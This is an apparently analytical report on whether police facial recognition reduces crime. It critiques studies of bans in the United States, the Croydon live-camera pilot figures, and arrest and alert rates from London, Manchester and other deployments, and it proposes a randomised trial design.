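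Taliaferro also tried Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, and the results depended heavily on whether the data were monthly, quarterly or yearly. In the monthly version, robbery fell by 3.290 per 100,000 people after a ban, a highly significant result. But the state average was only 3.30, so the estimate, taken literally, means that banning facial recognition almost eliminated robbery. The quarterly and yearly versions showed no significant change in robbery, though simple assault rose significantly in the yearly version. Estimates that vary this much are not a sound basis for claims for or against the technology.

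Taliaferro's analysis of cities across the country gives the opposite result for robbery. It compares the days just before a ban with the days just after it, without a comparison group. Robbery rose by 0.194 per 100,000 people a day in the 14-day window and by 0.094 in the 30-day window, or about 61 and 29 per cent of the daily average of 0.32. Both rises are statistically significant. In the windows of one, two and three days, robbery fell slightly, but not significantly.

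The two longer windows are weak evidence that bans on facial recognition increase robbery. Six of the 15 bans on Taliaferro's list date from June to September 2020, when cities were reopening after lockdowns and more people were on the streets to rob. The analysis has no comparison group, so any resulting rise in robbery would count as an effect of the bans. An error of a few weeks in a ban's date would also put the whole window in the wrong place. Leaving more robbers at liberty could hardly raise robbery by 61 per cent within a fortnight, so robbers would have had to hear about the ban and change their behaviour almost at once. Taliaferro also advises caution about the longer windows.

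Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, studied clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, instead of crime. They found that the rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across racial groups and for men and women. If the bans caused the fall, facial recognition had been helping police solve cases. That is compatible with Taliaferro's finding of no clear change in robbery, because a small fall in clearance rates might raise robbery by only a few per cent, too little to detect with eight bans. But the pandemic also disrupted police work, so a study of bans from this period has to separate the pandemic's effect on clearance rates from the effect of the bans.

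### Chicago and Milwaukee

A study of one city can examine a system more closely than a study of hundreds, but coincidence is more likely to distort its results. In *A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, Gao (2021) examined a system that the city's police began using in 2013. Its supplier, DataWorks Plus, described a library of 7 million criminal photographs, which police searched mainly with pictures from street cameras, Facebook and other sources.

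Gao compared the change in Chicago's crime between 2012 and 2013 with the change in Milwaukee, a nearby city whose police did not use facial recognition. From March 2013, vehicle theft fell significantly in Chicago relative to Milwaukee, by an average of 30.3 per cent. Gao found no significant difference for the other crimes, which were robbery, assault, homicide, sex offences, other theft, arson and criminal damage.

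Gao then used a forecasting program to predict Chicago's crime from its history between 2005 and 2012, and compared the forecasts with actual crime. In 2013 and 2014, vehicle theft was again lower than predicted. Robbery, theft and criminal damage also differed significantly from the forecasts in 2014. But when Gao tested changes in crime rates instead of their levels, none of the differences was significant. The robbery result also came a year after the system arrived, and a forecast based on one city's past cannot show whether the difference was a delayed effect of the technology or the result of something else that happened in 2014.

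The comparison with Milwaukee has the same difficulty. It has only one city on each side, so anything that affected vehicle theft in just one of them in 2013 would look like an effect of facial recognition. Gao searched council records and news reports for other causes and found only a change to parking charges, which seemed unlikely to matter. That search could easily have missed a police operation against car thieves. The two police forces also differed too much for a good comparison. According to the thesis, Milwaukee's police budget per resident was about three times Chicago's.

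Chicago's crime records are doubtful too. Gao cites an investigation by Chicago magazine, which found that police had misclassified or downgraded dozens of serious crimes, including robberies and assaults, or removed them from the figures. It is unclear whether they treated vehicle thefts the same way. If they did so more often in 2013 than in 2012, part of the recorded fall came from misreporting.

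Gao considers an effect on vehicle theft plausible because it happens in public and offenders often repeat it. But robbery and theft in the street also happen in public, and they did not fall relative to Milwaukee. If the technology prevented vehicle theft, thefts should have risen when police gave it up, but Taliaferro found that they fell slightly, if anything, after the Massachusetts bans.

Number plate readers are more obviously connected to vehicle theft than facial recognition is. A study described in City Journal found that vehicle theft fell by about 11 per cent in the year after police installed them, relative to comparison agencies. Other property crime in the same places did not fall as much, so a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation. The share of vehicle thefts that police solved also rose by about 16 per cent. Studies of facial recognition could use a similar check.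 If the technology works by identifying faces, crimes that cameras often record should fall more than crimes that they rarely record. Gao's results for 2013 do not show this pattern, since vehicle theft was the only one of several public crimes to fall.

### Why two studies disagree about racial gaps in arrests

Johnson's group has also studied racial gaps in arrests. The 268-city study found that facial recognition did not widen these gaps for violent offences. An earlier paper, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), compared 1,136 American cities in 2016 and found wider gaps in total arrests where police used the technology. Arrest rates in those cities were higher for Black people and lower for White people than in similar cities without it. The differences were mainly in arrests of adults.

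The 2022 study used propensity scores, which estimate how likely each police department is to have the technology given its other characteristics. Researchers can then give more weight to departments that resemble those in the other group. Johnson and colleagues used a federal survey of police departments, FBI crime data and census data. They also used a second model to predict arrests directly, so the estimate can still be sound if one of the two models is wrong. But the method can adjust only for differences that the data measure, and a single year of data can't show whether a city's racial gap widened after its police adopted facial recognition.

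The two findings can both be correct because they concern different arrests. In an invented example, police arrest 50 Black and 50 White people for violent offences both before and after they adopt the technology. For minor offences, they arrest 500 people from each group before adoption, and 550 Black and 480 White people afterwards. The gap in all arrests grows from zero to 70, while the gap in arrests for violence stays at zero.

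Such a pattern is plausible because officers have more discretion over minor offences. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) explains that people usually report violent crimes to the police, whereas records of minor offences depend more on what police decide to pursue. The Johnsons suggest in Scientific American that facial recognition widens racial gaps because police already concentrate on many Black neighbourhoods, and because officers trust the software too readily or follow its results selectively. Errors that affect Black people more often could widen these gaps further. These influences would probably matter less when a victim has reported a serious crime and detectives need further evidence.

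The difference in method is another possible explanation. Cities whose police already arrested Black people at unusually high rates may have been more likely to buy facial recognition. In a comparison within one year, that existing gap could look like an effect of the technology. The 268-city study followed each city over time, which removes any part of the gap that stayed constant.

The racial makeup of a police department may also matter. *AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments* (Han and Oh, 2025) followed 3,270 departments from 2016 to 2022. Surveillance technology was associated with a 7.6 per cent widening of racial disparities in departments where more than 83 per cent of officers were White, but with no such change in diverse departments. If the 1,136 cities in the 2022 study included more of these predominantly White departments than the later sample did, its average effect would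 be larger. However, Han and Oh counted facial recognition and number plate readers together, so the plate readers may have contributed as much to their result as facial recognition did. Following arrests for minor offences in the same 268 cities would help show whether the type of offence or the method explains the disagreement.

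## Crime figures before and after live cameras were used

The American studies mostly concern police who search photographs after a crime. The best-known crime figures for live facial recognition come from the pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The Met installed 15 cameras at the two ends of North End, the main shopping street, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). Vans with live facial recognition had often visited the area in the two years before the pilot.

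The first results came in January 2026, after 13 deployments and 103 arrests. The Metropolitan Police said in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that the pilot had helped to cut crime by 12 per cent in Fairfield, the ward that contains the town centre. A superintendent told the BBC that almost all types of crime had fallen, "certainly in shoplifting and robbery". In May the force published results for the full six months in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Officers had carried out 24 operations and made 173 arrests. Crime "in the area" was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was 21 per cent lower.

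A writer in The Spectator took these figures as evidence that the technology's benefits far outweigh its costs. In June, Rowley cited the fall in crime when he announced fixed cameras for the West End, and said of the technology that "it works" (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). However, *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026), from the trade magazine Police Professional, pointed out that the Met had given no evidence directly linking the fall in violence against women and girls to the cameras.

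In January the Met promised an evaluation of the pilot, but it does not appear to have published one. Its two announcements of results give percentages without the number of crimes used to calculate them. Neither includes a figure for robbery or a comparison with nearby wards or London as a whole.

### The monthly counts in Fairfield

Police forces in England and Wales publish monthly crime counts for small areas, so part of the claim can be checked. The table uses counts from *Crime in Fairfield* (2025) by CrimeRadar, a website that republishes this data. The pilot began in October.

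| Month in 2025 | All incidents | Same month in 2024 | Change | Robberies | Thefts from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,236 | 1,302 | −5.1% | 41 | 41 |
| July | 1,440 | 1,383 | +4.1% | 50 | 35 |
| August | 1,326 | 1,491 | −11.1% | 37 | 45 |
| September | 1,261 | 1,315 | −4.1% | 38 | 42 |
| October | 1,210 | 1,351 | −10.4% | 32 | 25 |
| November | 1,180 | 1,186 | −0.5% | 30 | 43 |

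The totals include anti-social behaviour, which the Met may have left out of its own figures. The website's boundary for Fairfield may also differ slightly from the official one, but its totals for October and November are within 2 per cent of the ward totals in Local Democracy's *Fairfield* (2026).

The biggest year-on-year fall in the table came in August, before the fixed cameras were in use. Crime was 4.2 per cent lower than in 2024 over the four earlier months combined, and 5.8 per cent lower in the first two months of the pilot. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance.

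The Met did not say what it compared to get its first figure of 12 per cent. If it compared October to December with the same months of 2024, crime in December must have fallen by more than a fifth, because the fall in October and November was much smaller. On these counts, incidents also fell by 12 per cent from the three months just before the pilot, from 4,027 in July to September 2025 to 3,561 in October to December. That match may be a coincidence, but if the Met did use those months, the comparison is a poor one, because crime in Fairfield also dropped in the autumn of 2024, when there were no fixed cameras. The monthly average fell by 9 per cent from July to September 2024 to October and November 2024, and by 11 per cent between the same months of 2025.

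The six-month figure is better because the Met compared the same months in both years. It is consistent with the counts above only if crime fell by about 13 per cent from December to March. A fall that grew over time could mean that offenders gradually learned about the cameras, but it could also be due to any other change that affected Croydon that winter.

Street crime counts are mixed. Robberies averaged 41.5 a month in the four earlier months and 31 in the first two months of the pilot, a fall of a quarter. If the risk of robbery had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. But robbery was already falling between July and September, and personal robbery across the borough had fallen by 29 per cent since 2023, according to Croydon Council's *Crime reduced by 4.1% in Croydon through strong partnerships*. Thefts from the person dropped sharply in October but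 returned to their earlier level in November.

CrimeRadar lists 62 incidents on or near North End in September, the month before the pilot, and 71 in November, when the cameras were in place. November is a busy month for shopping and the increase is within the range of chance, so this is not evidence that the cameras failed. Over the same period, incidents on or near a supermarket fell by 80, from 129 to 49, while the total for Fairfield fell by 81. Police may have arrested a prolific shoplifter, or a shop may have changed how it reported thefts, and either could shift the total for a whole ward.

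The Met's comparison year probably included some live facial recognition too. Live deployments in Croydon led to 249 arrests between the start of 2024 and the end of December 2025, 103 of them during the pilot. If the other 146 all came before the pilot, that is about seven a month, against 29 a month during it. If the technology reduces crime, the comparison would therefore understate its benefit.

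### Whether 101 hours could cut crime by a tenth

The pilot's 173 arrests came at a rate of one every 35 minutes of operation, which implies that the cameras were on for about 101 hours. That is 2.3 per cent of the 4,368 hours in the six-month pilot.

If crime in the area were spread evenly over the day and stopped completely whenever the cameras were on, total crime would have fallen by 2.3 per cent. Police choose busy hours, but even if crime were three times as frequent during deployments as on average, stopping all of it would have cut the total by only about 7 per cent. The cameras could have caused a fall of 10.5 per cent only if they also prevented a good deal of crime while switched off.

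The arrests could have reduced crime by putting offenders in custody. If the Met's "area" means Fairfield ward, and crime there stayed at about the same level all winter, a fall of 10.5 per cent is a little over 800 incidents, or almost five for each person arrested. The average arrest came halfway through the pilot, leaving three months in which custody could prevent crime. To account for the whole fall, all 173 people would have had to go into custody at once, and each would otherwise have had to commit almost five recorded offences in Fairfield in those three months. A few prolific shoplifters may offend that often, but the whole group is unlikely to have done so in Fairfield, since 39 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place outside the borough.

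The other possibility is that the cameras deter crime even after a deployment ends. In Fortaleza, the effect of police crackdowns ended when the officers left. But those crackdowns left nothing behind, whereas the Croydon cameras stay on their lampposts, and a thief may not know whether they are running. This is the most plausible way the cameras could have caused a fall as large as the Met reported. Interviews with local offenders could show whether they thought about the cameras.

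### Chance and other explanations

The number of crimes in a place varies from year to year even when nothing has changed. If crimes happen independently of one another, the standard deviation of a count, a measure of its typical variation, is roughly its square root. For a count of 1,000 that is about 32. A comparison of two years has to allow for variation in both. Suppose a ward records 1,000 crimes one winter and 900 the next:

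standard deviation of the difference = √(1,000 + 900) ≈ 44

Chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 85 (1.96 × 44) only one time in 20. The fall of 100 is larger than that, so it probably reflects a real change, but the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 2 to about 18 per cent.

However, crimes are not really independent. One thief may steal from ten shops in a week, and one police operation may add 20 drug offences to the figures. If this clustering doubles the variance (the square of the standard deviation), chance could produce differences of up to about 120, and a fall of 100 would no longer stand out.

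Fairfield has more crime than the ward in this example. Over six months, a fall of 10.5 per cent from about 8,000 incidents would be well outside the range of chance, even with clustering. Without the counts, it is impossible to tell whether the fall in violence against women and girls was also outside that range. A fall of 21 per cent from 300 offences to 237 would be hard to put down to chance, but the same percentage fall from 100 to 79 could easily be chance. The Met also singled out this category because it had the biggest reduction, so chance is likely to account for some of the fall.

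A fall in crime too large to be explained by chance could have causes other than the cameras. One is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. If 100 town centres all average 1,000 crimes a month, the ten with the highest counts in any given month will have about 1,055 each, purely by chance. If police send cameras to those ten, crime there will probably fall by about 5 per cent the next month, even if the cameras have no effect.

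The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. The town centre has had a lot of crime for years, so regression to the mean may explain less of any change in crime there than in a place picked after one bad month. But the year before the pilot was unusually bad for theft across London. Shoplifting in the capital rose by 37 per cent in the year to June 2025, and thefts from the person reached 103,931 in the year to March 2025, about three times the number nine years earlier, according to Full Fact's *Police data for London doesn’t show knife crime is up 72%*. The Met's baseline winter falls within both periods.

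Extra police may also have reduced crime. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the street throughout each Croydon deployment, and visible officers reduce crime even without facial recognition. Other patrols may have contributed too. In a July 2026 update for residents, the Metropolitan Police (2026) listed additional town centre patrols funded by the Home Office, along with regular stop and search and the fixed cameras. By October the patrols also covered North End. These updates date from after the pilot, so they do not prove that the same patrols were out during it, but they show that police tend to use several measures at once in a place with a crime problem.

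Croydon Council reported that crime across the borough fell by 4.1 per cent over a year. It credited its community safety strategy, which involves the fire brigade, the probation service and health services as well as the police. Subtracting this from the 10.5 per cent fall leaves about 6 percentage points that the general trend in the borough would not explain. This is only a rough difference-in-differences estimate, because the two periods may not match and the borough figure includes the town centre.

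Finally, some crime may have moved. A thief who avoids North End could steal on a side street in the same ward, which would leave the ward total unchanged. If he moved to a shopping street in the next ward, Fairfield's figures would fall without any reduction in crime across London. Most studies of ordinary cameras and police patrols found little displacement, so this is probably not the main explanation. The Met's counts for neighbouring wards would show whether it happened.

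### Claims from London, Sussex and Perth

London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record. Rowley attributed this to the Met's skill at solving murders, its action against organised crime, and innovations such as facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

Murder also fell in large American cities in 2025. The Council on Criminal Justice found that the homicide rate in 35 of them was 21 per cent lower than in 2024, and that robbery fell by 23 per cent in the 34 cities with robbery data. Homicides fell in 31 of the 35 cities, and by about 40 per cent in Denver, Washington and Omaha. The Council warns that its figures are not evidence that any policy succeeded or failed, and the same caution should apply to London. A number as small as 97 also varies by chance. Even if the risk stayed the same,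 two successive years would often differ by ten murders or more.

Rough arithmetic suggests that live facial recognition can have prevented very few murders by keeping people in custody. London has about 9 million people, so 97 murders is roughly one for every 93,000 people. The Met made 1,135 arrests with the technology in 2025. If the people arrested were 100 times as likely to kill someone as the average Londoner, and all of them spent a full year in custody, the arrests would have prevented about one murder. Retrospective searches may have helped detectives solve murders, which may have stopped some killers from killing again or deterred other people. That is closer to what Rowley described, but he would need evidence from murder investigations to support it.

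The police and crime commissioner for Sussex, the official elected to oversee the county's police, said that offences had fallen by nearly 10 per cent in areas where police used live facial recognition. Biometric Update reports that the force had deployed its van only eight times by then. The latest deployment was part of Winter of Action, a national campaign that also increased police patrols. Eight deployments of a few hours each are even less likely to have caused a 10 per cent fall than the 101 hours in Croydon.

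After a trial in Perth, Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, told the local radio station 6PR that the 79 arrests were only part of the result and that the main aim was deterrence (*Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial*, 2026). He would rather people who intend harm stay away than have police catch them "on the quiet". Most criminologists would agree, since preventing an assault is better than solving one. But the station's article contains no crime figures, and Blanch's measures of success were police visibility and public support, both of which a force could achieve without preventing any robberies.

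### The phones that nobody stole in South Wales

The most precise estimate comes from South Wales. Thieves stole 216 phones at four concerts on a 2020 tour by the band Slipknot. South Wales Police then used live facial recognition at another concert on the tour. They arrested one person there, and another person they had identified escaped. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the police and crime commissioner estimated that the deployment had spared the force about 54 phone theft investigations, which would have cost it £12,744. He put the total saving to society at £439,668. Biometric Update's *UK police report facial recognition deters crime, saves money, gains public trust* gives both sums.

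The 54 is the average for the four earlier concerts (216 ÷ 4). The Home Office guide's concert example, which gives a figure of around 220 expected thefts, seems to describe the same event, since police there also made a single arrest. If so, the guide uses the total for four concerts as the number for one, and overstates the expected thefts about fourfold.

The smaller number also changes the likely explanation, because a team of two or three pickpockets could well steal 54 phones in an evening. If police arrested one of them at the door and a second fled, the cameras may have prevented most of the thefts by helping police catch thieves rather than by deterring them. That would be a success, and would show that a short watchlist aimed at a specific group can work.

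The estimate is still based on one evening. If the same team of thieves followed the tour and skipped some dates, a concert without thefts would be unremarkable. The publicity may also have prompted fans to look after their phones, which would be a benefit of the warning, not the software. The police cost comes to £236 a phone, which is believable, but the saving to society comes to £8,142 a phone, several times the price of even an expensive one. If the calculation mistakenly covered all 216 phones, the saving would be £2,036 each.

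South Wales Police also advertised the technology before a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff in 2023, partly to deter crime. The cameras produced no matches or arrests. Supporters can read that as successful deterrence and critics as a waste of money, but there is no comparison to show which is right.

### A trial that could isolate the effect

British police "trials" of live facial recognition were ordinary operations in which officers looked for wanted people. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* counts ten by the Met between 2016 and 2019 and 69 by South Wales Police between 2017 and 2020. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the South Wales operations could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, Computer Weekly reports. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which accompanied its plans for a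 new law, predicts that more use of the technology will reduce crime, but does not estimate by how much and says that further evidence of effectiveness is needed.

A randomised trial could supply that evidence, but no police force appears to have run one for live facial recognition. Such a trial would choose at random which places or days get the cameras. Hotspots with rising crime, extra patrols or a local strategy against shoplifting would then be about equally common in the groups with and without cameras, so they would no longer distort the comparison.

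The trial would need three groups of hotspots. The first would get full deployments, with cameras, warning signs and officers. The second would get the same number of officers for the same hours, without cameras or signs. The third would get ordinary policing. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of facial recognition, and the difference between the second and third would be the effect of the officers. If the trial compared only the first and third groups, its estimate of the effect of facial recognition would include the effect of the officers.

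Researchers could randomise either places or days, depending on how long they expect the effect to last. If they randomise places, each hotspot stays in its group for perhaps six months, so the trial can measure the effects of offenders being in custody and of lasting deterrence. One town centre would be too few, because each group needs about 1,500 street crimes to give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall. If a hotspot has 100 robberies and thefts from the person in six months, each group needs 15 hotspots, or 30 if clustering doubles the variance.

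A trial can compare days by using cameras on the same street on some afternoons and not on others. This design suits an effect that ends when the camera van leaves. If a busy afternoon has one street crime on average, about 110 afternoons with cameras and 110 with officers alone would be enough to detect a 35 per cent fall, the size of the effect in Fortaleza. At its 2025 rate of 231 deployments a year, the Met could finish such a trial within 12 months. Detecting a 10 per cent fall would take about 1,500 afternoons with cameras, or more than six years of deployments at that rate. If deterrence lasts into the next day, it also reduces crime on days without cameras, so the trial underestimates the effect.

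In either design, the researchers should count crime in the surrounding streets, to detect displacement, and in the days after each deployment. They should also use a measure independent of police records, such as ambulance call-outs for assaults or a survey of shoppers, because officers on the street may record offences that would otherwise go unnoticed. Before the study starts, they should publish which outcome they will treat as the main one. Otherwise the force could check many types of crime afterwards and report only the one that fell most.

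There are not enough cameras for every hotspot, so some places go without them even when no coin toss is used. This weakens an objection police may raise, that a coin toss would leave wanted people free in the places that lose. The law and police guidance also require a reason for each deployment, so the draw should include only places where a senior officer would have approved one anyway.

The current expansion of live facial recognition offers a good opportunity to measure its effect on crime. The Met says that its West End cameras will not stay permanently in one place and that officers can move them as crime shifts. It plans to install more across London from 2027. When the government promised 40 more vans, it had not settled which forces would get them or when, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. If the Home Office chose the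 order of delivery at random, the forces still waiting for a van would serve as a comparison group until every force had one, at almost no extra cost.

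## What live trials recorded, from faces scanned to arrests

Several police forces have published how many faces they scanned in live deployments, how many alerts followed and how many people they arrested. These figures show how often a deployment finds someone the police are looking for, and how much that depends on the place and the watchlist.

The early results were poor. At one of the Met's ten trials, in Stratford in 2018, observers saw officers stop one person, and police made no arrests (Dearden, 2018, *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*).

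Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the ten trials and followed each alert to its outcome. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people stopped, eight had been correctly matched to someone on the watchlist and 14 had not. The system was therefore demonstrably right in 8 of 42 cases, or 19 per cent. Their review, as quoted by Garbett, called it "highly possible" that a court would rule against the technology. Statewatch's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a short notice of the review, makes the stronger claim that the review found the trials unlawful.

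South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras produced 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of them were false. The force blamed low-quality pictures from other agencies. Fortune (2018) reported that the cameras produced ten correct alerts and seven false ones at a smaller event, an Elvis festival.

Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the South Wales project judged that the software could find people officers would probably have missed, but only after considerable investment and changes to how police worked. It worked less well with large crowds and in poor light. The researchers preferred the name "assisted facial recognition" because officers, not the software, decide whom to stop. Their judgement that officers would probably have missed these people is plausible, but they had no comparison group to test it.

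Police tested facial recognition on about 300 volunteer commuters at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, and on volunteers playing wanted people at the Nice carnival in 2019. With volunteers, researchers know who walked past, so they can count the faces that the system missed. The German government reported that the Berlin systems recognised more than 80 per cent of the faces. But volunteers have no reason to avoid the camera and nobody tries to arrest them, so these tests could not show whether police would catch more offenders.

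Yeung and Li compared the trials in all four places and found no clear evidence of operational benefits, according to the University of Birmingham. A correct match leads to a lawful arrest only if trained officers are in the right position and coordinate well, and the Met had not fully worked out how to do this. The London trials concentrated on catching wanted people and did not try to assess harm to anyone else. Yeung and Li describe a "presumption to intervene", in which officers routinely approached people after an alert, although an alert alone does not give police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone.

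### Current figures

Live deployments now lead to far more arrests and far fewer false alerts. The South East Londoner reports that the false share of the Met's alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020, when there were only three deployments, to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) records 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The force made 203 deployments that year, which produced 2,077 alerts, according to Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

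The table lists these figures with more recent ones. The 2026 totals for London are sums of the 295 deployments in the Metropolitan Police log, and the Manchester totals are sums of the 56 deployments in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

| Police force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
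| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | 31 |
| Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 1,500 | 32 |
| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | Not published | 1 | 173 | 37 |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to 2 July 2026 | 678,000 | 263 | 2 | 76 | 11 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 | 9 |
| British Transport Police, from February 2026 | Over 500,000 | Not published | 1 | 0 | 0 |

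The Met's 2026 row includes the second half of the Croydon pilot, which is also counted in the pilot's own figures. Western Australia's row uses 122 arrests, but its police commissioner said 79 on the radio, which would make the rate about 6. The face counts are estimates, and a shopper who walks past twice counts twice.

Biometric Update reports two other results, which are too small or incomplete for the table. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and had 61 alerts, all correct. That is about half the Met's alert rate. A Home Office immigration trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 scanned about 7,500 faces over eight deployments and led to one arrest or other disposal.

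By October 2025 the Metropolitan Police had made over 1,400 arrests using live facial recognition, and over 1,000 of those people, roughly seven in ten, had received a charge or a caution (a formal warning for someone who admits an offence). So 100,000 faces scanned in London led to about 66 alerts, 31 arrests and 22 charges or cautions. In Croydon the share of arrested people who were charged or cautioned was higher, at 78 per cent, or 193 of the 249 people arrested between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police. Some of the other cases may still have been open, and someone arrested for missing a court date may go back to court without a new charge.

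### Why some deployments find more people than others

The Met's arrests per 100,000 faces vary about tenfold between places, even with the same threshold and watchlists of similar length, so a difference in this rate between two systems does not necessarily mean that one works better.

In 2026 the Met ran 14 deployments in the West End, at Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Leicester Square and Piccadilly Circus. The cameras scanned about 509,000 faces and officers made 45 arrests, or 9 per 100,000 faces, the same rate as in Western Australia. At Catford in south-east London, four deployments scanned about 26,000 faces and led to 23 arrests, or 89 per 100,000. The most likely reason is that West End crowds include many tourists and commuters, who are unlikely to be on a list of people wanted in London, while more of the passers-by in Catford are probably local.

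The West End deployments also led to fewer arrests per session, about three against almost six in Catford, despite the huge crowds. A deployment at Tottenham Court Road on 23 April scanned 55,970 faces in six and a half hours and led to three arrests. A week earlier in Croydon, officers had made nine arrests from 12,510 faces in less than half the time. The fixed cameras the Met plans to put in the West End will scan many more people for each arrest than the Croydon cameras did, unless the force finds a watchlist that suits the area better.

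The length of the watchlist is the other obvious explanation, and Greater Manchester's records allow a rough test. The force used lists of around 3,000 people in autumn 2025 and lists of roughly 9,000 to 14,000 from mid-December.

| Greater Manchester watchlists | Faces scanned | Alerts per 100,000 faces | Arrests per 100,000 faces | Other outcomes per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 3,000 people | 179,000 | 24 | 11 | 4 |
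| Around 9,000 to 14,000 people | 499,000 | 44 | 11 | 23 |

The longer lists almost doubled the alert rate but did not change the arrest rate. Instead, there were more "other" outcomes, a category that the register does not define. Most of the people added to the lists were probably not wanted for arrest. The force made only 20 arrests with the shorter lists, and it later visited more small towns, so a moderate increase in the arrest rate might not show in these figures. But if the new names had been as likely to lead to an arrest as the old ones, the arrest rate would have at least tripled.

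British Transport Police, which covers the railways, uses a much narrower watchlist. In its trial at London stations, which began in February 2026, it looks only for people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, according to *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026). By August, no alert had led to a confirmed match. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the cameras had scanned over 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Met's rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests.

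The force told Jaffer that it had deliberately set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people, so the cameras may have missed some wanted people. A list limited to serious offenders also gives the system far fewer people to find. The Met's arrest totals come from a list of 17,000 to 19,000 people wanted or monitored for all sorts of reasons. Live cameras searching only for the worst street offenders, such as robbers, may find almost nobody.

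Garbett makes the opposite complaint about the Met, comparing its deployments to a fishing trawler. She points out that on 18 July 2024 the force's watchlist held nearly 50 people for every face scanned. That was an extreme case, since the average deployment in 2026 scanned about 15,800 faces against a list of around 17,900 people. Her broader point still stands, because the lists barely differ in length from place to place.

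### The people police stop but do not arrest

Garbett counts about 1,130 arrests in 2025, and 925 Londoners whom police stopped because of the cameras but took no further action against. She argues that each had their day disrupted and was probably embarrassed. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the campaign group Big Brother Watch also objects that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's 2024–25 report supports this, with only 46 per cent of alerts leading to an arrest.

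But few of the 925 can have been misidentified. In the 2026 log, about 1,050 alerts ended in no action, but only 17 of all the alerts were false. In most of the other no-action cases, the system had found the right person. The log also includes alerts that officers never confirmed, so some "no action" entries may not have involved a stop.

Many of these people were on the watchlist because of court conditions, and the Metropolitan Police says officers found a breach 21 per cent of the time. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had broken their conditions.

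The value of such checks depends on what they prevent. A sex offender who expects to be stopped may be more careful to obey a court order. The same check seems less likely to prevent a phone theft, unless the order concerns theft or keeps the person out of a shopping street. The 925 stops should therefore count partly as supervision of known offenders and partly as a burden on people who were complying, rather than as 925 mistakes.

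### How often wanted people pass the cameras

A facial recognition system can find people only if they walk past its cameras while it is on. The Met's watchlist is equal in size to about 0.2 per cent of London's population of 9 million. If people on the list passed the cameras as often as everyone else, and the system recognised all of them, it would produce about 200 alerts per 100,000 faces scanned. In 2026 it produced 62 alerts per 100,000 faces.

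Several things could explain the gap. Some people on the list will have left London, or may be avoiding busy places. Visitors from elsewhere add to the number of faces scanned but not to the number of matches. The software also misses some faces. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests that people on the list are harder to find than a random Londoner, even though the Met mostly places the cameras at crime hotspots.

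How often the cameras return to a street makes a large difference. The Met's roughly 110 hours on North End in Croydon between January and mid-October 2026 amount to about 4 per cent of the daytime, counting ten hours a day. Suppose that a wanted man walks down the street once a week at a random time of day, and that the system always recognises him. The chance that he passes a working camera at least once in those 41 weeks is

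1 − (1 − 0.04)^41 ≈ 0.8

If he goes there once a month, his chance of passing the cameras is about 30 per cent. On Chrisp Street in Poplar, east London, the cameras ran for one afternoon, for about five hours, so even a weekly visitor would have had only a 7 per cent chance of passing them. Cameras are therefore good at finding a place's regular visitors when police deploy them there repeatedly, but will mostly miss those people when deployed occasionally across the city.

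The arrest rate in Croydon has not fallen so far, though it might be expected to as police catch the regulars and others learn to stay away. The Metropolitan Police figures for the pilot work out at 37 arrests per 100,000 faces scanned. In the 18 deployments on North End from mid-April to mid-October 2026, officers made 149 arrests from about 359,000 faces, or 42 per 100,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

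People on a watchlist have more reason than anyone to avoid North End, yet they kept turning up. This is some evidence against the idea that the Croydon cameras deter crime even when they are off. However, some of these people may not have known they were on the list, or that the cameras existed. A thief who is not on the list might also react differently, for instance by walking down the street but not stealing there.

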